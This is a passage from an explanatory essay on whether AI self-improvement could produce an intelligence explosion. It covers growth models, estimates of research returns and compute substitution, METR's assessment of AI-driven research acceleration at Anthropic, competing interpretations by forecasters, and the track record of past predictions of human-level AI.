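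Growth eventually becomes exponential here because every round produces one doubling. If better researchers also achieve more in each three-month round, growth is faster. Li and colleagues put a fixed delay into Jones's equation, so that improvements add to the workforce only after some time. They prove that any delay, however short, removes the singularity. With a three-month delay, for example, the labour in any three-month period depends only on improvements made before the period began, and a finite amount of labour produces a finite amount of progress. But if the returns to research are above 1, growth still becomes double-exponential. With a three-month delay and the average values from Chan and colleagues, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so going from a thousandfold to a millionfold improvement then takes about as long as going from a millionfold to a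 trillionfold.

By Ord's theorem, improvement in separate rounds leads to a singularity if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to an infinite amount. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length is infinite, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by a huge and growing factor. If the rounds shrink just slightly faster, with the nth round taking 1/n^1.01 years, their total length is finite, and there is a singularity even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

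So a falling doubling time does not mean that growth will reach infinity. The doubling time can fall towards zero even if every round takes three months, because each round achieves more. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If this pattern continued, the measure would outpace every exponential but never reach infinity.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could approach zero. AI has many feedback loops, which take anywhere from decades for a new way of making chips to seconds for an AI agent that rewrites the software around it. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the slower parts stay the same. This is an engineering judgement, which the theorem does not prove, but it is a safe basis for ruling out a literal infinity.

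A minimum generation time also helps in checking less extreme claims. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software improving at ten times today's pace would double about every two weeks. If rounds took three months, each would have to improve the software roughly a hundredfold. A forecaster who expects that pace should explain either how one round could achieve so much or how rounds could become much shorter, for example by improving the same model repeatedly without retraining it.

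### What to measure

The value of the growth exponent depends on the choice of measure. If software efficiency grows with an exponent of 1.39, the square of efficiency grows with an exponent of about 1.2. The square also has twice the growth rate, so both measures give the same date for the singularity. Tadepalli notes that technology has no natural units, which is why data can identify the returns to research but not β on its own.

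If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so two people looking at the same systems can disagree about whether progress is exponential if one measures A and the other measures its logarithm. A singularity appears in both measures, because the logarithm of a quantity becomes infinite whenever the quantity does.

Whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time can depend on how progress is measured. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of one kind of task right and improves by one percentage point a month. It fails once in 10 tasks at first, once in 20 after five months and once in 100 after nine. After ten months it never fails, so the average number of tasks between failures is infinite. Yet its accuracy has only risen at a steady rate, and the system may still be unable to do any other kind of task.

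Ord warns that a widely used measure of AI progress behaves somewhat like this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a system succeeds half the time. An infinite result would mean that the system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test, but it could still lack abilities that the test leaves out, such as creativity or learning on the job. The measure is useful for following progress, but a fitted curve that reaches infinity on some date is poor evidence of an intelligence explosion on that date.

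### Why today's returns cannot settle it

Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the entire future path of A, and researchers can only measure part of it. Suppose three technologies start out growing at 100% a year, with exponents of 0.99, 1 and 1.01. After ten years they have improved by factors of about 14,000, 22,000 and 38,000. Measurements of AI are too rough to tell these apart reliably, yet the first technology's growth rate will keep falling while the third is on course for a singularity.

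The exponent can also change as AI improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by replacing the fixed powers in Jones's equation with variable responses. A shortage of human judgement, data or computing power can weaken the feedback loop after progress has started to accelerate, which would turn an apparent explosion into a temporary burst of growth. Ord concludes that measured returns above 1 are evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 are evidence against it, but neither is conclusive.

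This limit matters less for forecasts that do not involve infinity. Software has to improve about 370-fold, or 8.5 doublings, for progress to become ten times faster at an exponent of 1.39. At the pace Chan and colleagues start from, one doubling every 4.5 months, that would take a little over three years. The exponent would have to hold over that 370-fold range, which is a much smaller extrapolation than one to infinity.

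Even then, an observer might notice the acceleration late. Li and colleagues treat progress as a series of separate improvements that arrive at random times. They ask how many improvements an ideal observer, who sees every one and knows the original pace, needs to tell accelerating from steady progress with at most a 5% chance of error. If each improvement raises A by 1%, their formula gives about 130 improvements, by which point about 40% of the expected time to the singularity has passed. If each one doubles A, the observer needs only eight or nine, but about 90% of the expected time has passed by then.

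Large improvements also make the date harder to predict, even for a forecaster who knows every parameter exactly. With the average values of λ and β, the equation without randomness reaches infinity after about 17 months. The middle 90% of outcomes lie between 15.5 and 17.9 months if progress comes in 1% steps, but between 7 and 57 months if it comes in tenfold jumps.

### From human speed to a plateau

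Ord sketches an intelligence explosion that fits all of these limits. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, each round gets shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential for a while. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and growth slows, which makes the whole curve S-shaped.

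The steep exponential in the middle assumes that each round improves A by the same percentage. The ceiling could also be much lower than people usually imagine. Ord lists limits on what neural networks can do with a given amount of computing power, what silicon chips can do, and what AI can learn from the available data. An explosion might stop at any of these limits, well short of the greatest intelligence that physics allows.

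A low limit on self-improvement, or slow rounds of it, would not make the process safe, because even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year.

Where Good wrote "unquestionably", the equations give conditions. Better AI has to add to research faster than the remaining problems get harder, and AI has to learn the remaining human tasks quickly enough. The explosion's speed then depends on how long each round of improvement takes and how much it achieves, and its size depends on how high the ceiling is. People who disagree about Good's argument can use the equations to find which quantity they disagree about. But the equations don't give the values of these quantities, or the date on which AI takes over the research. Yudkowsky, who wanted more of this kind of mathematics, listed the date of an intelligence explosion among things people would like to know but probably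 can't.

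## Measuring the missing engineering quantities

The equations of self-improvement require at least four inputs that a general argument cannot supply: the returns to research, how far research labour can replace the computing power used in experiments, how much of the research AI already does, and how long it takes to train and test a new system. Researchers have estimated the first three, though their estimates differ widely, and have published very little about the fourth. An outside measurement of how much faster progress has become at one company, Anthropic, has also been available since November 2026.

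### Returns to research

Researchers usually estimate the returns to research, the ratio λ/β in the growth model, by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. If software improves faster, each doubling of effort produces more than one doubling of software performance.

Eth and Davidson made this comparison in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought. They used the number of human researchers in the field as a stand-in for effort, and found that AI software was probably improving faster than the effort needed to sustain it was growing. They concluded that the first AI systems able to do all AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months, even on the same chips.

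Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho were more hesitant in 2024. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), they found it possible that returns are high enough for a singularity, but their evidence was imperfect and varied by context. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues use, 1.2 to 1.9, are compatible with both views, since all are above 1 but the lowest is not far above it.

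The main weakness of these comparisons is that researchers were not the only input that grew. Suppose that software efficiency doubles every year, the number of researchers every two years, and the computing power for experiments every eight months. Someone who counts only researchers finds that efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of input, so the returns are 2. But if researchers and computing power matter equally, the combined input doubles every year and the returns to both together are 1. AI labour would supply only half of that input, so with no new chips the returns would be 0.5 and progress would slow down. The same history can therefore support an explosion or rule one out, depending on how much of the past progress came from added computing power.

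### Whether labour can replace computing power

An idea for better AI is worth little until somebody has tested it, and tests use chips. If AI supplied a million extra researchers and no extra chips, most of them might spend their time waiting. Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. Whitfill and Wu add it to Jones's equation:

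A' = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power for research, L is research labour and θ is a constant. F combines K and L in a way that depends on σ, and φ equals 1 − β in Jones's version. Whitfill and Wu then ask when progress would become explosive if AI could do everything human researchers do but nobody added chips.

- If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. The condition is φ + λ > 1, which is the same as returns to research above 1.
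- If σ is exactly 1, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight of computing power. This is harder to meet, because extra labour counts for less.
- If σ is below 1, chips eventually limit progress however much labour there is. The condition becomes φ > 1, which means that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. A fixed team of humans would then speed up without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

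The estimate of σ comes from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Computation became much cheaper over this period while wages did not, and the companies used far more computation per employee, so the two inputs are probably good substitutes. Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computation was associated with about 2.6% more research computing per employee, so σ is about 2.6.

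Their second version counts experiments instead of raw computation. A company may have to test an idea at close to the size of its largest model to know whether it will work there. The largest models grew faster than computation got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still shifted their spending from staff towards computing, so they apparently could not use labour to avoid the expensive experiments. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more experiments.

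So the two versions disagree because the price of computing power fell relative to wages while the price of a large experiment rose. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between them. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, let alone reversed it. The second has seriously flawed data. Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use for research, so the paper assumes that it was always one-third of the amount used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong.

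A low σ would rule out endless acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, but it could still allow a large speed-up. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, unlimited labour could raise total research effort 16-fold at a σ of 0.8, twofold at 0.5 and not at all at zero. The 16-fold limit is high enough to allow an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it.

AI researchers mostly expect chips to be the constraint. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which researchers imagined having abundant cognitive labour. Most said the main obstacle to faster progress would be the time experiments take to run, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power. These opinions are informed, but none of the researchers had experienced having such abundant labour.

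Better researchers can also get more from the same chips by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best models in December needed three or four times as much computing power as the best human attempts.

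This is the most direct evidence so far that AI labour can partly replace chips. If the two inputs have equal weight, getting 2.3 times as much out of each chip would speed up software progress by about 50%. But eight tasks are a small sample, and an advantage on tasks of this size may not carry over to near-frontier experiments, which are the ones that matter in the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model.

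### How much of the research AI does

A growth model requires an estimate of how much AI multiplies the useful work of a research team. Companies mostly report quantities that are easier to count. In *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity rather than quality.

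At both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, AI's share of the code written is also far higher than the share of work it completes with little human help. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). At Anthropic, AI completed 26% of work with only high-level supervision in August. The two companies count different things, so these figures can't be used to judge which is further ahead.

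Test results can mislead in the same direction. Forecasters often extrapolate METR's benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such extrapolations with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research tasks are messier than test tasks, so a forecast of automation based on test tasks alone will probably be too early. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

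An alternative is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. When Anthropic used such a survey in a risk report in February, METR (2026) judged that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. There is still no good public estimate of how much AI multiplies research labour, which is why a measurement of AI's effect on progress attracted so much attention.

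### How long a round takes

Generation time is the least documented quantity. The best public figure comes from Chan and colleagues, who say training runs take three months or more. That covers only one step, since a full round also includes the experiments before a training run, the tests after it, and the time researchers need to start making good use of the new system.

Release dates are a poor substitute for measuring the feedback loop. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026. Each offered a different compromise between speed and depth, so they were probably variants of one generation rather than the products of four trips around the loop.

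It is also unclear which loop to time. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, distinguish between changing a model's parameters, which requires training, and changing the software around it, such as its memory, tools and working procedures. An AI system might revise that software many times during one training run. AI can also shorten training, but the known gains are small. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut language models' training time by 1%, which is less than a day of a three-month run.

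### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR asked how much faster the company's models were improving, and then how much of the change was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR did the work. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models free of charge. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely examine Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

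The measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR took the period from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Since then, the scores of Anthropic's best models have risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier rate, the last year's progress would have taken about two years.

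That interval describes the statistical uncertainty within one analysis. When METR varied its analytical choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

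The evidence for a lasting change in pace depends largely on models that the public has never used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no lasting change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Adding the most recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This matters for forecasting because a single jump would be no reason to expect another, whereas a lasting change in pace might be.

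METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but is substantially uncertain. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, its own speed-up is about 1.7. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, but thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life".

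Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work.

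The redactions make the 80% figure especially hard to use. Outsiders can compare the 1.9 with public benchmark scores, but they have to take the attribution to AI on trust. METR earned some of that trust by disclosing the redactions, listing reasons it might be wrong in either direction, and reporting that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period. Anthropic's own estimate was also similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two.

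### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling implies something much bigger, because research labour is only one of several inputs to progress. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps.

The first separates software from chips. Progress in AI capabilities comes partly from better algorithms and partly from bigger training runs. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so better algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If algorithms used to provide half of all progress, their pace has to triple for overall progress to double in speed, and if they used to provide two-thirds, it has to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of two- to threefold.

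Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally and that σ is 1, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour if computing power for experiments stays on its old trend. Doubling the pace then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic hires people at roughly the old rate, so AI has to supply more and more labour to keep the new pace going. Cotra thinks the necessary increase might be about tenfold after several months, though she says substantially more or less is plausible. By tenfold she means every researcher thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would get in each other's way.

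The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate of how much AI has sped up overall progress. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to different estimates. The middle row uses the 1.7 that follows from METR's main estimate, and the bottom row makes the same adjustment to the figure for all developers.

| Speed-up of overall progress due to AI | Labour needed if algorithms provided half of earlier progress | Labour needed if they provided two-thirds |
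|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 times | 6.3 times |
| 1.7 | 5.8 times | 4.2 times |
| 1.3 | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |

Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report, a speedup of about 12 times from AI. But the staff figure comes from informal polls that employees answered with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. All of METR's objections to Anthropic's earlier survey apply more strongly to these polls.

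Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later changed his mind. His main objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is to the assumption that compute for experiments stayed on trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experimental compute. A company whose researchers had become much more productive would want to give them more chips, and it would be strange if Anthropic had not done so. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, experimental compute at twice its trend level speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 on its own. Tadepalli therefore expects chips to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI labour does.

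He also tests the labour figure by asking what researchers would give up to keep their AI. If AI really made each of them seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing power, to losing its best models. The 98% is consistent with a rule that output rises with the square root of headcount, under which a sevenfold speed-up equals having 49 times as many people. Tadepalli suspects that few of the researchers would accept that trade. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question about using the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. On the same assumptions, AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast.

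OpenAI's survey has weaknesses too. It leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, it covers a different company, and people may find it as hard to imagine losing two-fifths of their colleagues as to estimate a multiple. Still, the question describes a concrete choice, and the answers are so far from 12 that at least one of the two methods must be badly wrong. Tadepalli thinks the true speed-up from AI labour is higher than the survey implies, though not by much. His point about experimental computing power is stronger, because Anthropic could settle it by publishing one series of numbers.

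### What Google DeepMind reported

If AI now speeds up research this much, other leading companies should notice it too. Google published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on a new model, in October 2026. That month, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Decrypt also reported that the company's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

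Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later. He told the Financial Times on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, as Faisal reports. AI systems were helping researchers to design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and find errors in new models, though he did not claim that the loop runs without people.

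Both statements may be true. AI may have become more useful during the autumn. It may also have contributed a great deal without raising the pace of progress, which would otherwise have slowed as good ideas became harder to find. It follows from Cotra's third step that a company can depend heavily on AI research without accelerating. The October report is better evidence about acceleration because it compares an index with its earlier trend, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave no number.

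A week before the interview, Tadepalli cited DeepMind's recovery as evidence against a decisive AI advantage. DeepMind's recent models have nearly caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although its own figures on research automation look weaker than METR's picture of Anthropic. If Kavukcuoglu is right about the cause, this argument is much weaker, but it still counts against the idea that the company with the best internal AI will inevitably pull away from the rest.

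### Whether the acceleration compounds

Cotra then considers a feedback loop in which researchers who do a year's work in a month build better AI, which speeds them up again. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year." Other forecasters also moved their dates after METR's report, including Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect AI that outperforms human AI researchers in 2027.

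One observed doubling is compatible with very different futures. Suppose, to simplify, that the pace rose from 1 to 2 while Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in the year to October 2026. The pace might now stay at 2, or each further two years' worth of progress might raise it by another 1 or double it.

| Years after October 2026 | Pace stays the same | Pace rises by 1 each time | Pace doubles each time |
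|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 1.25 | 2 | 3.7 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | no value |

In the last column, the pace becomes infinite after about 17 months. Extrapolating to superintelligence within a year requires something like the growth in this column. METR's data contain only one change of pace on which to base a choice among the three columns.

Checking each link in the feedback loop would give better evidence. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort leads to better AI. If METR is right, Davidson says, the first link is much stronger than he had thought, because two years' worth of progress on the index provided a great deal of extra labour. The third may be a bit stronger too, since some of the acceleration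 apparently came from progress getting easier.

Davidson has learned much less about the second link, where chips could become the bottleneck. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour hardly helps. In the example with equal weights, a σ of 0.5 limits the gain in research effort to a factor of two, while Cotra's first step requires algorithms to improve about 2.5 to three times as fast if overall progress has doubled. So if AI labour caused most of the speed-up, σ is probably above 0.5. But the result is also consistent with computing power limiting progress to five times the old pace, because Anthropic has not come near that limit. METR saw no significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones. Some better algorithms may also work only in larger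 models, and researchers would then need bigger training runs to benefit from them. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way".

The first link might weaken as well. Liu and colleagues stress that an AI system can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements. If people always use the same procedure to propose, test and select changes, a series of better systems shows that the procedure works, not that it is improving. Anthropic's index measures performance on well-specified tasks, but compounding depends on abilities such as choosing what to investigate. The TasteVal results support the case for compounding, because they measure part of the ability to choose what to investigate directly and show it improving quickly.

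Even if AI research were fully automated, the last part of Cotra's extrapolation would remain uncertain. Superintelligence requires AI to surpass people in nearly everything, and Tadepalli points out that sceptics have mostly doubted this step rather than the automation of AI research. They argue that progress in other fields depends on data that researchers cannot collect inside a computer. METR studied how fast Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks, so its findings are not evidence against that argument.

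## Past predictions and base rates

People were predicting when human-level AI would arrive decades before anyone could measure how much research AI does. They relied mostly on judgement, and many of their dates have passed. The record only partly supports the popular claim that experts always say AI is twenty years away and are always wrong. The best-known study behind that claim contains a serious mistake, and forecasts from the past two years have mostly underestimated progress.

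### The prediction database

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled the best-known collection of AI predictions for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala used this database in their 2012 paper.

To compare the 95 predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. He had to guess how to read some phrases, such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range with its midpoint 15 years away or an end date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that this method could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant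 much the same thing.

The predicted years varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. But 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts likewise found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait.

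The most damaging finding in Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, came from a misread spreadsheet. About a third of the 62 "expert" predictions fell in the range of 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date. Their 62 "experts" were the entries marked "expert authority", which apparently meant that the date rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge the mistake.

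Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by what the forecasters actually did.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Researchers working on general AI predict much like futurists and expect success sooner than other AI researchers do. They may know more about the subject, but people who think general AI is near also have more reason to work on it. The samples are also small. AI Impacts counted 13 predictions by general-AI researchers since 2000, 16 by other AI researchers and six in each of the remaining groups.

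AI Impacts cleaned the database by removing survey results, duplicates and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some predictions that were missing. The resulting 65 predictions still had a median year of 2030. A bigger problem than these errors is that people who predict an exciting date are more likely to announce it. Surveys of similar groups gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements did.

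All six public predictions in the database from before 1980 put human-level AI less than thirty years away. But when Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers at about that time, their most common answer was more than fifty years, according to MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?*. That answer turned out to be right. The database therefore shows what people announced, which was often more optimistic than what researchers in the field believed.

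Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 failed predictions had about the same time horizons as the whole set, and they inferred that newer predictions probably shared the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, six of these predictions have failed: three ten-year, two twenty-year and one thirty-year. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions, because many of the longer ones have not had time to fail.

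AI Impacts avoided this problem by comparing predictions made before 2000 with later ones, and found that the two groups expected similar waits. This is some evidence that forecasters paid little attention to developments in the field.

### What makes an expert accurate

Research on expert judgement gives good reason to expect inaccurate dates for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala report that experts tend to do well when the task repeats, the material stays stable, the problem divides into parts, objective methods of analysis exist and, above all, they soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters who give a 70% chance of rain learn the result the next day and can adjust. Someone who dates human-level AI makes a single prediction about a machine that has never existed, and may wait decades for the result. The only clear advantage Armstrong and Sotala found for AI forecasting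 was that everybody expects some errors.

Forecasters can improve their forecasts by breaking the question into parts, building a model and publishing interim predictions that events will soon test. Simple models often predict better than the experts who supplied their criteria. Many of the forecasters in the database took none of these steps and relied on intuition.

A prediction's reliability also depends on whether the remaining work needs effort or insight. People estimate effort reasonably well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but rarely by a ridiculous margin. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come. In a story MIRI retells, the mathematician David Hilbert said in the early 1920s that probably everyone in his audience would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and nobody would see a proof of a certain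 result about transcendental numbers. Mathematicians proved the third within a few years and Fermat's theorem in 1994, but the Riemann hypothesis is still unproved. Anyone who predicts dates for AI from computing speed alone is assuming that all the remaining work is effort.

Choosing forecasters by reputation does not solve the problem. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compared the scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research began, with Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised the field from outside. The scientists should have been more reliable by any reasonable standard, but their predictions were wildly inaccurate, while Dreyfus's were very good.

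### How Good, Vinge and Kurzweil did

Good's date passed without an ultraintelligent machine. He had only called its arrival by then "more probable than not", which leaves up to a 50% chance of failure, so this one miss does not show that he was badly overconfident. Some of the field's leading figures have been wrong by decades. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1967 that the problem of AI would be substantially solved within a generation. The archive leaves out predictions that came true, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

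Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. Nobody had built such an intelligence by then, but "the means" is so vague that a defender could point to the large neural networks of that year. Vinge also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and the 2030 limit is still four years away.

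Vinge had also predicted that hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s if the singularity was not going to happen. The result was ambiguous, because individual processors stopped getting much faster at about that time but computation kept getting cheaper. According to MIRI, Vinge acknowledged in a 2003 reprint of his essay that enough hardware for AI might arrive without the software.

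Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained well over a hundred predictions about 2009. In 2010 he counted 86% of them as correct or essentially correct. Armstrong and colleagues gave the predictions to volunteer assessors, who found roughly as many right as wrong. That is surprisingly good for ten-year predictions, but it means Kurzweil's own scoring was very inaccurate. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's predictions about 2019, and the assessors judged more than half of them false.

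Kurzweil's two most famous dates, 2029 and 2045, have not yet arrived. His record with consumer technology makes him more credible than someone with no record at all. But most of those predictions projected existing products a decade ahead, so they are weak evidence that he can predict when an unprecedented event will happen.

### The outside view and its reference classes

The outside view means judging a case by the record of similar cases, its reference class, rather than by its own details. Someone planning a kitchen renovation could add up the estimated time for each job, or could ask how long the neighbours' renovations took. Asking the neighbours often gives a better estimate, because their totals include unplanned delays. The base rate is the share of cases in the reference class with a given outcome, such as renovations that took more than three months.

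Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that the outside view improves accuracy in at least some fields. They also observe that people who use it rarely explain why their cases belong together. For an intelligence explosion, at least four classes are available, and they disagree:

- In the class of confident public dates for human-level AI, nearly every date that has come due was too early, so the next one probably is too.
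- Kurzweil puts AI in a class with processor speeds, disk sizes and other computing trends, which have kept improving exponentially for decades.
- Hanson's class is the great accelerations in economic growth, farming and industry, which suggest another within about a century.
- In the class of recent forecasts of AI test scores, reality has mostly arrived sooner than people expected.

A forecaster can therefore get almost any answer by choosing the class. The best way to settle the dispute is to ask what the members of a class share that could cause the outcome. Most of the failed dates came from unaided judgement about a distant event, so they are good evidence against another date produced that way. They are much weaker evidence about machines, because the machines of 1965, 1988 and 2026 have very little in common.

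### Seventy years without success

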